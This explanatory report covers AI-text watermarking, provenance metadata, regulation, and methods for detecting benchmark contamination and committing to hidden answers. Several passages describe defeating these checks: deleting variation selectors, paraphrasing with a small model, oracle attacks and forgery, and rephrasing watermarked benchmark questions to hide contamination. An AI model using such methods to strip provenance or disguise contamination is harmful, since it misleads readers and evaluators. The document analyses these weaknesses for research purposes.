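| Cleaning steps of The Pile, another training dataset | 123 |

A signed record needs every byte, so losing seven characters could be as bad as losing them all. Ordinary copying between websites seems to do less damage than one might expect, but anyone who wants to remove the record can delete every variation selector with one line of code.

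C2PA's scheme also breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors, according to Constable and Hadley (2026) in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for the committee that maintains Unicode. Unicode has abandoned several earlier attempts to put metadata into invisible characters, partly because they can disrupt searching and the display of text. Constable and Hadley concede that C2PA's design is unlikely to cause those particular problems.

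### Searching for a matching output

Another approach keeps a copy of what AI systems write instead of altering the text. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes letting readers highlight a passage and see, within one click, any watermark or signed record and any exact matches elsewhere on the web. It calls these matches "fuzzy" provenance because they give clues about a text's origin but don't always establish it.

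In an optional extension, AI companies would let search engines index what their free models write. Each conversation would have its own web address and date, but would leave out the user's questions and personal details. The memo estimates that even with ChatGPT's 200 million weekly users at the time, this would add only billions of conversations a year, which search engines could handle.

Such an index could be more useful than a label for dating a page. Suppose it contained a conversation from April 2026 in which a chatbot wrote the combinatorics page word for word. Two long texts rarely match by accident, so either the page's owner copied the chatbot or the chatbot reproduced an older page. The match alone wouldn't show which. But if the conversation contained several drafts that gradually turned into the page, it would be far more likely that the owner copied the chatbot.

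The company that runs the chatbot would also control the index, and it could be the company accused of copying. Regular anchoring would show that no entries were added later, but not that none were left out. The proposal doesn't cover paid models or models that people run on their own computers, and changing a few words may defeat an exact search.

The memo also acknowledges objections unrelated to dating. Readers might identify a user from the answers alone, and competitors could train their models on those answers. It suggests letting users opt out, but a forger could then easily avoid leaving a trace.

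### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software then draws one at random. Google's SynthID Text changes the draw:

1. From a secret key and the last few words, the software computes a random-looking bit, 0 or 1, for every candidate.
2. It draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities.
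3. It keeps the one whose bit is 1, or picks either if the bits are equal.

The actual system runs a tournament of several rounds with new bits in each, but one round is enough to explain the test. In text written without the key, about half the words should have a bit of 1. In watermarked text, the share is higher. If *d* is the chance that the two draws give different words, the expected share is

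1/2 + *d*/4,

because two different words give at least one 1 three times out of four. When both draws give the same word, there is nothing to choose between.

The detector uses the key to recompute the bits. If *k* of *n* words have a bit of 1, it calculates

*z* = (2*k* − *n*)/√*n*,

which measures how far the count is above what chance would produce. In watermarked text, *z* is on average (*d*/2)√*n*.

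| Text | Words | *d* | Expected words with a 1 | *z* | Chance of at least this count without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 200 | 0.8 | 140 | 5.7 | About 1 in 100 million |
| One sentence of it | 20 | 0.8 | 14 | 1.8 | 6% |
| Formal proof | 200 | 0.2 | 110 | 1.4 | 9% |

The proof would need 3,200 words to match the essay's *z*. SynthID's extra rounds get more evidence from each word, so it needs less text, but they don't help when the model has only one sensible next word. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security, treats such predictable text, including computer code and factual answers, as impossible to watermark. In a combinatorics proof, most of the watermark signal would probably be in the explanations between the formulas.

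### Paraphrasing and open models

This kind of watermark survives copying because the pattern is in the words, but rewriting weakens it. SynthID computes each word's bit from that word and the four before it, so replacing one word scrambles its own bit and the next four. Replacing a random 10% of the words leaves only about 59% (0.9⁵) of the bits intact, and the essay's *z* falls from 5.7 to about 3.3.

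Real paraphrasing does more damage to watermarks. *SAMark* (2026) set its detectors to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. On one collection of web text, SynthID's detection rate was at least 99% for unedited output but fell to between 23% and 53% under three attacks. In another comparison, a stronger attack cut the rate from 23.8% to 10.4%.

The attacker doesn't need a powerful model. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) paraphrased texts with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and kept only versions that scored as close in meaning on an automatic measure. It argues that paraphrasing matters most in court, because a defence lawyer can say that the meaning is unchanged and nobody destroyed evidence.

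Watermarks survive paraphrasing better when the model chooses whole sentences by their meaning. The more practical version of *PMark* (2025) detected more than 90% of paraphrased texts at the same 1% false-positive rate. The PMark and SAMark results both come from researchers testing their own methods, so independent tests may find a smaller advantage over rivals. These methods are also slower, because the model has to write several candidate sentences and discard most of them.

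Better watermarks wouldn't solve the problem of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The watermarking step is normally in the software that picks words from the model's output, not in the model itself, so someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out.

Forgery is also a problem. *PASA* (2026) cites evidence that attackers can train a model to write text that another system's detector accepts as that system's own. If a company lets everyone use its detector, an attacker can keep editing a text until the mark disappears, which *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) calls an oracle attack. If the company keeps the detector private, readers have to trust the company's results.

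### What would a watermark prove about the combinatorics page?

A genuine watermark gives an earliest possible date, because nobody could have produced it before the system went into use. Google introduced SynthID Text in 2024, so a page with its watermark can't have existed in its present wording in 2021. A provider that changed its key every month could narrow the date further. It could also encode the month in the text as a short message, using methods like the one in *Look It Up* (2026), although inserting a word can shift every later bit of the message.

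Like an anachronism, a watermark dates only the present wording, not the solution.

Readers should also be careful if the accused company says it has found its own watermark on the page. By trying a million keys, it could find one that gives even a human text a *z* of about 4.8 by luck. The company could rule out trying many keys if it had published a hash of its key before anyone found the page.

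A missing watermark doesn't prove who wrote a page or when. An unmarked page may come from a person, an open-weight model, a company that doesn't use watermarks or a paraphrasing tool. Even if a third of all machine-written pages carried a detectable watermark, a reader who was 50% confident that a person wrote a page should be only 60% confident after finding no watermark.

### Legal duties in Europe and China

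Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. It covers text as well as images, audio and video. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December, as Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* explains. It now applies to both old and new systems.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, notes that companies don't have to label content published before the rules applied. Tools that only assist with editing and don't substantially change what the user supplied are also exempt. A chatbot that only tidied the English of an old proof might therefore leave no mark, and the owner of the combinatorics page might claim that this is all the chatbot did.

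The law doesn't prescribe a particular technique. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code in June. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code's options include signed, timestamped metadata and hard-to-remove watermarks, while stored logs are more suitable for text than for pictures but not sufficient by themselves. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reported that the EU was still working on a common technical standard when the December deadline arrived.

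Whether to enforce marking rules for plain text remains disputed. Constable and Hadley wrote in January that Microsoft would argue against it. If regulators agreed, text copied out of a chat window could legally lose its mark.

Since 1 September 2025, China's labelling rules have required visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in file metadata. The hidden label identifies the provider and gives the item a number, but the rules don't require it to include a date. Platforms must check for these labels and warn users about content that is, or appears to be, synthetic. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, though this may deter businesses more than anonymous forgers.

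### Will signed publishing become normal?

Supporters of Content Credentials expect signing to spread because it needs little new technology. C2PA (2025) explains that it built the format from established standards so that existing systems could adopt it easily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Leica released the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023, that Adobe includes it in its editing software, and that image generators attach records to their output. Developers can also sign models and datasets the same way.

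If most newspapers, journals and universities signed and timestamped what they published, a reader could date an article without finding an old snapshot. A supposed *Guardian* article from 2030 without a signature and timestamp would look suspicious. This would help, particularly now that many publishers block the Internet Archive.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that publishers choose whether to sign their content, and that screenshots and most uploads strip the signed records. *Media Integrity and Authentication* considers these records ideal for well-intentioned people who want to disclose where something came from, but easy for others to remove.

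The critics seem right about synthetic backfill. Even if nearly everyone signs new pages by 2030, a forger can avoid suspicion by backdating a page to before signing was common. Nobody would expect a mathematician's personal website from 2021 to have a Content Credential.

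## How do dates expose benchmark contamination?

The dispute over the combinatorics page depends on the date of a single text. A *benchmark*, a standard set of questions for comparing AI models, can have hundreds of dated questions, so people can look across all of them for a pattern that suggests *contamination*. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions, their answers or close variants were in a model's training data, in which case a high score may come from memory rather than skill.

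In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues mixed copies of a mathematics test into the training data of small models. Even a single copy reduced a model's prediction error on the test to a level that they estimated no amount of uncontaminated data could reach.

### Comparing old and new questions

Most developers don't publish their training data, but they often say when it ends. The basic test compares a model's accuracy on questions published before that cutoff with its accuracy on later ones. The model could have memorised the old questions but not the new ones, so a drop after the cutoff suggests contamination.

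Suppose a model with training data up to June 2025 takes a test of 400 programming problems, half of them from before that date. It solves 65% of the old problems and 45% of the new ones. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two accuracies, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of problems, the standard error of the gap is

√(*a*₁(1 − *a*₁)/*n*₁ + *a*₂(1 − *a*₂)/*n*₂),

or 4.9 percentage points here. The 20-point gap is four times as large, and luck alone would produce one like it less than once in 10,000 tests.

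But the new problems may simply be harder:

| | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 120 of 160 | 10 of 40 | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| After the cutoff | 60 of 80 | 30 of 120 | 90 of 200 (45%) |

In both periods, this model solved 75% of the easy problems and 25% of the hard ones. The whole gap comes from the larger number of hard problems after the cutoff. A second model whose training data covers both periods can serve as a check. If its accuracy on the same test also falls by 20 points, the new problems are probably harder.

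The dates also have to be right, and contest organisers sometimes reuse old problems. If a quarter of the "new" problems had been online for years, a true gap of 20 points would be measured as 15. The same would happen if a quarter of the "old" problems were really new ones that had been backdated. The comparison also needs the right cutoff, but a model's knowledge of a particular website may end well before the date its developer reports.

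A less reliable method is to compare models that could have seen a benchmark with models that couldn't. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this with 12 models and found that for 9 of 11 benchmarks, none of the models was old enough to be clean. In a larger set of 69 models, the only clean ones were a few old, weak models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, exposure seemed to help or hurt depending on how they averaged the results.

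### Codeforces and Project Euler

In March 2023, Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten old problems from among the easiest on Codeforces, a programming contest website, and none of ten recent ones. If a problem's age made no difference, all ten successes would fall on the old problems only about once in 185,000 tries.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, tested this on a much larger scale. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo about 8,100 problems from Codeforces and 840 from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. The reported cutoff for both models was September 2021.

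They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. A model that relies on memory should do better on widely copied problems, but only on those from before its cutoff. This test is more convincing than just comparing scores on old and new problems, because harder new problems would lower the scores without necessarily removing the effect of popularity.

The table shows how much each step up on a logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions multiplied the odds of success, after adjusting for difficulty. A value of 1 means no effect.

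| Model and website | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 1.045 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Codeforces | 1.025 | 1.014 |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | 1.478 | No problems solved |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Project Euler | 1.277 | No problems solved |

An odds ratio of 1.478 raises a 50% chance of success to 60%, while 1.045 raises it only to 51%. The Codeforces effect for GPT-4 is small, but the change at the cutoff looks real because the post-cutoff 95% confidence interval, 0.986 to 1.014, excludes the pre-cutoff value. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the post-cutoff interval includes the pre-cutoff value, so the effect may not have changed. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this model may have seen more material from after its cutoff.

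The Project Euler result is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Neither model solved any of the roughly 70 newer problems, so the researchers couldn't measure whether popularity affected success on them, and those problems may have been too hard for both models. When the researchers asked the models to recall each problem's title from its number, popularity made no difference, which fits the memory explanation less well.

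*To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (2024) gave good evidence that GPT-4 had learned from Codeforces solutions. Researchers still find that models do worse on tasks published after their training cutoff. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's success rate on programming tasks fell from 52.0% before its cutoff to 32.8% after it in Java, and from 35.8% to 21.6% in Scala. In Haskell and OCaml, which are much rarer in training data, the rate was low both before and after the cutoff.

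### What does a flat curve mean?

Developers of new benchmarks often report that scores don't drop after the cutoff, and find this reassuring. Some of these checks are weak. *LongSocialBench* (2026) compared Stack Exchange discussions from 2008 to 2018 with Hacker News discussions from early 2026. Models did no better on the old ones, but if the Hacker News questions were easier, that could have hidden the benefit of memory. *LongSocialBench* acknowledges that it can't rule out contamination.

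*InteractBench* (2026) moved the dividing date forward a year at a time and found only gradual changes in six models' scores. That counts against a sudden loss of memorised answers at one date, but a gradual decline could still occur because newer problems have fewer copies online. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) used the better method of comparing tasks of similar difficulty, but had only 40 tasks. An o4-mini agent's score fell from 64.6 to 42.1 on easy tasks and rose from 12.2 to 20.1 on hard ones, with error margins of up to 21 points.

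In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found a more fundamental problem. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted over 26 months on arXiv, a public repository of research papers. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from the papers into 1,643 questions, each with one definite answer that took more than five steps to reach. They then gave the questions to eight models from four developers, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

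The models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 3.8. If they had benefited from reading the earlier papers, their scores should have dropped. In physics, all eight models did better on questions from newer papers. In mathematics, six did better and two did worse.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that o4-mini had changed the material so much that the models no longer recognised it. To test this, they made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of the same papers, keeping the original wording around each blank. Accuracy on these questions did drop after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three older models but only 0.7 to 2.3 points for three newer ones. With about 2,000 blanks, luck could easily produce drops as small as those of the newer models, so the evidence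 from the older models is more convincing.

They then tried the reverse on 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop. They used o4-mini to reword the problems, for example by turning numbers in an array into weights in a list, while keeping the same method of solution. The drop disappeared on the reworded problems. Rewording worked less reliably on questions about news events from Wikipedia, where GPT-4o-mini's drop only shrank from 7.6 to 5.0 points.

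A last experiment used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, a model with public training data, and 40 papers known to be in that data. It relied on influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected an answer. Among a sample of 10,000 documents, the source paper ranked as the most influential for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the questions written by o4-mini. Although the model had trained on these papers, its answers to the o4-mini questions seemed to draw on them much less.

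A flat curve can therefore mean either that the model never saw the source or that it saw the source but could make little use of it. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants a fair score, but the curve can't show whether the source was in the training data. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a drop as proof that a model is uncontaminated.

The rise after the cutoff remains unexplained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that as more papers appear each year, more of them may contain easy results. If so, easier questions could have hidden some benefit from memory.

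### Can a model's probabilities show what it has read?

*Membership inference* uses the probabilities a model gives to a text's words to estimate whether the text was in the model's training data. A model usually gives higher probabilities to text it was trained on.

Min-K% takes the *k*% of words in a passage that the model gave the lowest probabilities and averages −ln *p* over them, where *p* is a word's probability. Suppose a passage has ten words and *k* is 20, so only the two least likely words count. If their probabilities are 0.05 and 0.08, the score is (3.00 + 2.53)/2, or about 2.8. If the two least likely words in a second ten-word passage have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004, its score is about 6.2. The first passage is more likely to have been in the training data, because the model gave its least likely words higher probabilities.

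To test a method for detecting whether a model has seen a text, researchers need texts that the model has seen and texts that it hasn't. If the model's training cutoff is known, they can easily use Wikipedia articles from before the cutoff as seen texts and later articles as unseen ones. But the later articles also contain new names, events and expressions, so a method could do well by recognising newer text without detecting whether the model had seen it.

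Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how much this matters using the Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, is public. They scored methods by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the largest model, Min-K% scored 0.517 when seen and unseen Wikipedia articles came from the same period. It scored 0.719 when the unseen articles came from August 2023 or later, more than three years after the seen ones.

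Overlap with the training data helps explain the difference. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in unseen articles from the same period also appeared in the training data, compared with 13.9% for the later articles.

Small edits can also defeat these methods. Duan and colleagues replaced one word or word piece in each training passage with a random one. A method based on average surprise, set to flag 10% of unseen passages, flagged practically none of the edited ones. A single odd word was enough to make a passage look new, even though the model had trained on the rest of it.

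Later studies confirmed the problem with dates. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, trained a simple program to separate the "seen" and "unseen" texts in six common test sets by their words alone, without using the language model, and found strong differences in all six. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) similarly concluded that Min-K% had been detecting the period a text came from rather than whether the model had trained on it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) warns that WikiMIA-24, an updated test set with a later dividing date, probably has the same flaw, and also reports results on a harder set.

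Membership inference would be especially misleading in the combinatorics case. If the page's owner copied the proof from the model in 2026, the model would likely assign the text a high probability because it had generated it. The resulting Min-K% score would then wrongly suggest that the page had been in the training data.

### Searching the training data

When the training data is public, anyone can search it for the test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexes 46 terabytes of text so that an exact phrase can be found in seconds. The index covers the Pile (text up to 2020), the DCLM-baseline dataset (up to 2022) and three Common Crawl collections from early 2025.

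To check a question, they took 50-character strings from it, starting at each word, and calculated

*η* = strings found in the corpus / all strings checked.

A question counted as "dirty" if *η* was at least 80%. By this measure, 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and 40.1% of the passages from SQuAD, a reading test, were dirty in DCLM-baseline. In most dirty cases, the correct answer appeared with the question.

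None of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, were dirty in the two older corpora, but three were dirty in the January 2025 crawl and only one in the next. A single crawl can easily miss a page that another collects. A match in a fixed old corpus shows that the text existed by the corpus's date and was in data available for training.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that exact search can miss a question after small changes in wording. A reader searching for the combinatorics proof's key lemma would also miss a page that stated it in different notation. Even if the search found nothing, the accused company could still have used private data or an unindexed crawl.

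Developers with access to all their own data use similar searches to remove test questions before training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of open models, describes a search for eight-word sequences from 208 benchmarks that gave more weight to rare sequences. Matching documents were removed for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports scores. Even in the most affected part of the data, only 0.026% of documents matched. The low rate is reassuring about exact copies of test questions but much less so about rewritten ones.

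### Rewritten test questions

A chatbot can easily turn a test question into a new one with different names, numbers and phrasing but the same solution. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such variants in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They converted texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning, found the closest matches to each test question, and had a language model judge whether learning the matching text would be enough to solve the question.

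Researchers found at least one variant in the training data for 76% of a set of Codeforces problems and for every question in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does the same thing. This exercise is so standard that it would be strange if it were missing. The 100% figure therefore partly reflects how ordinary MBPP's questions are rather than how often they leaked.

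Spiesberger and colleagues tested the published filtering methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team, along with several standard ones, on these variants. None removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the methods together removed 10.9% for Codeforces and 0.6% for MBPP. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) points out that translated questions can also get past filters because they share few words with the originals, yet they can still raise scores on the originals.

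The researchers also tested whether variants help a model by training Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the other half, whose questions it had not seen in any form. In another experiment, only 4 in 10,000 training items were variants, the rate the researchers had estimated for real training data, and scores on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

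Accuracy on a related benchmark barely changed, so the models seem to have improved at MuSR's kind of question without getting much better at reasoning. But that benchmark is a poor check, because Olmo 3 scored little better than guessing on it.

If training on variants of benchmark questions is common, it seriously weakens the before-and-after test. Suppose a benchmark adds new questions in the same style every month. Training on variants of the old ones could raise scores on both old and new questions by 20 points. Scores would then show no drop on the newer questions, and the test would miss the contamination.

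Rewriting also makes it hard to decide when a question was published:

```
2019   a contest publishes a problem
2024   a chatbot rewrites it as a story about train timetables
2025   the story enters a model's training data
2026   a new benchmark publishes another rewrite of the problem
```

The current wording of the 2026 question first appeared after the model's training cutoff, so the question passes the usual test for contamination. But the model has already trained on the solution.

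Contamination can also be detected without dates, by comparing a model's scores on original questions and on paraphrases of them. A model that memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng tested this method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. It detected most of the models trained on the original questions but none of those trained on paraphrases. A third set of entirely new questions revealed the contamination in the latter group, which scored 33 percentage points higher on the paraphrases than on the new questions. This comparison only works if the new questions are in fact new and about as hard as the paraphrases.

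### Marking a test before its release

A benchmark's author can make contamination easier to detect later by putting a *canary string*, a long random code, in every file. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code, it must have been trained on text that contained it, since nobody could guess it.

The best-known canary belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have all reproduced it, so the filtering has clearly not worked as intended. It also reports that Google has confirmed that it chooses not to filter by canary strings and uses other methods to remove benchmarks. Gemini may therefore have learned the string from pages that contained no test questions, such as blog posts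 about AI testing. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* goes too far when it infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

A canary also disappears when someone copies a question without it. A watermark in the wording of the questions is harder to lose. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had a language model rephrase every question before release. As with SynthID, the software used a secret key and the preceding words to favour a random half of the vocabulary, called green.

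To test a suspect model, the author feeds it the questions and records its top prediction for the next word at each point. These predictions should be green about half the time if the model has never seen the questions, and slightly more often if it trained on them. If *G* of *N* predictions are green, the *p*-value is the chance of getting at least *G* heads in *N* tosses of a fair coin.

In one experiment, a model that had trained on the benchmark 16 times chose green for 53% of about 47,000 predictions. That is barely above half, but with so many predictions the *p*-value is about 2 × 10⁻³⁹. The researchers also varied how much contamination billion-parameter models had. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are sets of school science questions.

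| Times in training | ARC-Easy: score gain | ARC-Easy: *p*-value | ARC-Challenge: score gain | ARC-Challenge: *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.5 | none | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4.3 points | 0.001 | 3.1 points | 0.06 |
| 8 | 9.5 points | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 points | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 16 | 18.2 points | below 10⁻¹² | 24.9 points | below 10⁻¹² |

The test therefore works best when contamination has raised the score a lot and the benchmark is large. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong *if* the model is clean. Sander and colleagues wrongly describe it as a limit on the probability that the model is clean. Someone who tested 1,000 clean models would expect about one *p*-value of 0.001 or less.

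This method needs no publication dates or cutoffs, but it can't help with benchmarks that are already public. It works best if the suspect model divides text into the same word pieces as the model that rephrased the questions. Sander and colleagues designed it for accidental contamination, and a developer who wanted to cheat could weaken the watermark by rephrasing the questions again. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found that a weaker watermark went undetected after four repetitions, with *p*-values of 0.61 and 0.13 on two benchmarks.

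### Refreshing or retiring a benchmark

Roberts and colleagues urged benchmark authors to release questions gradually instead of all at once. LiveCodeBench and LiveBench add new questions over time, so users can score a model only on questions dated after its training cutoff. Xu and colleagues found no contaminated LiveCodeBench questions in any of the corpora they checked, though their search for exact matches would have missed rewritten ones.

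Testing a new model only on questions published after its training cutoff leaves few questions to use. If a benchmark adds 30 problems a month, a model tested three months after its cutoff has only 90. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5.3 percentage points, too large to separate models of similar ability. Reducing it to 2 points would take 625 problems, or almost two years of releases, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

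Whether this effort is worthwhile depends partly on whether contamination changes how models rank or raises all their scores together. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions and found almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.997. But *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of forecasting, found a correlation of only 0.532 between rankings on all 208 questions and rankings on the 94 clean ones, with Claude Opus falling from second place to ninth.

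Some of that reshuffling is probably noise, because there are few clean questions. But forecasting is also unusually sensitive to dates, because a model with a later cutoff may have been trained on the outcomes. Rankings seem most reliable when all the models have had similar exposure to the test.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, has a fixed set of 500 tasks taken from real problems in 12 public Python projects, and the original fixes are online. All the tasks are older than the cutoffs of current models, so there are no newer ones for a before-and-after comparison. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) describes a more direct check.

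For each task, GPT-5 received the description and the original fix, then questioned another model for up to 15 turns to get it to reproduce what it had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced some original fixes or exact details of the tasks. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. These examples are much stronger evidence of contamination than a drop in average scores. GPT-5 could give hints because it had the answer, so OpenAI used a second model to check for them.

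The audit also found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks OpenAI examined, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently. Some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the task never mentioned. A model that memorized the original fix can supply that name, but a capable model that didn't will fail the test. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a score well above 84% could reflect memorization more than skill. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

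OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Its earlier checks had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, but that was not enough to make it a good test.

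The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. When Epoch AI runs the benchmark, it blocks internet access and deletes all Git history from after each problem was reported. Otherwise, a model could look up the fix during the test, even if it had never seen the fix in training.

OpenAI now hopes that experienced programmers will write new benchmarks from scratch. Keeping the answers private would make leaks less likely, but outsiders would then need a way to check that the answers existed before the test and that the model couldn't have seen them.

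## How can a test show that its answers were unavailable?

Cryptography can prove almost conclusively that a benchmark's private answers existed before the test. Proving that the model couldn't have seen them is much harder, because somebody else may have published the same answers years ago.

### Commit and reveal

A *commitment* is a published value that fixes a hidden text, so that its author can reveal it later but not change it. In the simplest version, the organiser publishes a hash of the answers, lets the models take the test, and then publishes the answers. Anyone can hash the answers and compare the result with the published hash. If the organiser changed an answer after seeing the results, the hashes won't match.

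Publishing a hash of the answer doesn't keep it secret if people can hash every possible answer and compare the results. Suppose the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the organiser publishes the hash of "512". A participant can hash all 1,000 numbers in about a millisecond and find the match. A yes-or-no question takes at most two tries. Even ten yes-or-no answers hashed together have only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations.

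The organiser can prevent this with a *salt*, a long random number that goes in front of the answer before hashing:

```
before the test, publish:   c = H(salt + answer)
after the test, publish:    the salt and the answer
anyone can check:           H(salt + answer) = c
```

A participant now has to guess the salt as well, so its length matters. A 32-bit salt multiplies the 1,000 guesses by 4.3 billion, but a computer that tries ten billion hashes a second would still finish in about seven minutes. With a 128-bit salt, the same computer would need about 10²⁴ years.

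If the organiser reveals the answers one at a time, each needs its own salt. Otherwise the first reveal gives away the shared salt, and people can use it to guess the rest. The organiser should also announce the salt's length in advance. If the hashed text ends in "8f42", it could be a salt ending in "8f" with the answer 42, or a salt ending in "8f4" with the answer 2. An organiser who hadn't fixed the length could choose between them after the test.

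For long answers, such as proofs, the organiser can publish an encrypted file and release the key later. Everyone then has an encrypted copy of the answers, so the organiser can't lose them. But some kinds of encryption let the organiser change the answers after publishing the file. With a one-time pad, which combines the text with an equally long random key, the organiser can later make up a key that decrypts the file to any other text of the same length. Publishing a salted hash of the answers with the file prevents this.

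A successful reveal shows that the organiser had fixed the answers by the time the commitment appeared, and a timestamp can prove when that was to people who weren't watching. The reveal doesn't show that the answers were right, that the organiser kept them secret, or that nobody else had published them.

Suppose a mathematician had privately solved the combinatorics problem, committed to the proof with a hash in January 2026, then used the problem to test the company's model. The page dated 2021 would be just as much of a problem for the company, because a hash of one person's proof can't show what was on other people's websites.

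### Ten lemmas with encrypted proofs

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran a public test of this kind, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They posted ten lemmas (small results that help to prove larger ones) from their own unpublished research. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less. They encrypted the proofs on 5 February and released them on 13 February, and in between anyone could try any AI system on the lemmas.

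They wrote that the answers had never appeared on the internet, in talks or in any public forum, but this was wrong for at least one problem.

Problem 1 came from Martin Hairer and concerned a probability measure used in quantum field theory. Hairer had once posted a note with a very short sketch of the proof on his home page, and an archive had a copy, according to Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. When the organisers tested ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, its answer quoted the note and wrongly described it as containing a detailed proof. The leak didn't produce a correct answer in the organisers' tests, but it meant the problem was no longer a clean test, because a model that solved it might have started from the sketch.

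The organisers got an essentially correct answer to problem 9. Joe Kileel, who wrote the problem, then explained that it was a variant of a theorem in a paper he had co-written in 2024. The paper dealt with the third-order case, and the problem asked about the fourth. Howlett reports that a nearly identical proof already existed, but Kileel is more cautious and notes that the model's argument differed from his. The prompt for that run included an instruction not to search the web, so if the 2024 paper helped, the model had probably learned it in training.

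The answer to problem 10 was also correct, and it used a faster method than the one that the problem's author, Tammy Kolda, had encrypted. Kolda knew that language models often reproduce existing solutions, so she searched for a few technical terms and found the answer's main idea in a paper from 2016. Her own solution didn't contain that idea. The model could have learned the faster method elsewhere even if she had kept her solution completely secret.

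In the organisers' own tests, models solved only problems 9 and 10, so both successes had a possible source in the literature. They are still some evidence of mathematical ability, since mathematicians often adapt earlier results, but they are much weaker evidence that a model can find a new argument without help.

The organisers had also exposed the questions to Google and OpenAI by testing them on the companies' models. They turned off the setting that lets companies train on chats, but Google still kept chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. A question sent to OpenAI on 4 February could therefore have stayed on its servers until 6 March, three weeks after the answers came out. This exposure could have given a company a head start on the problems, though it would not have revealed the encrypted proofs.

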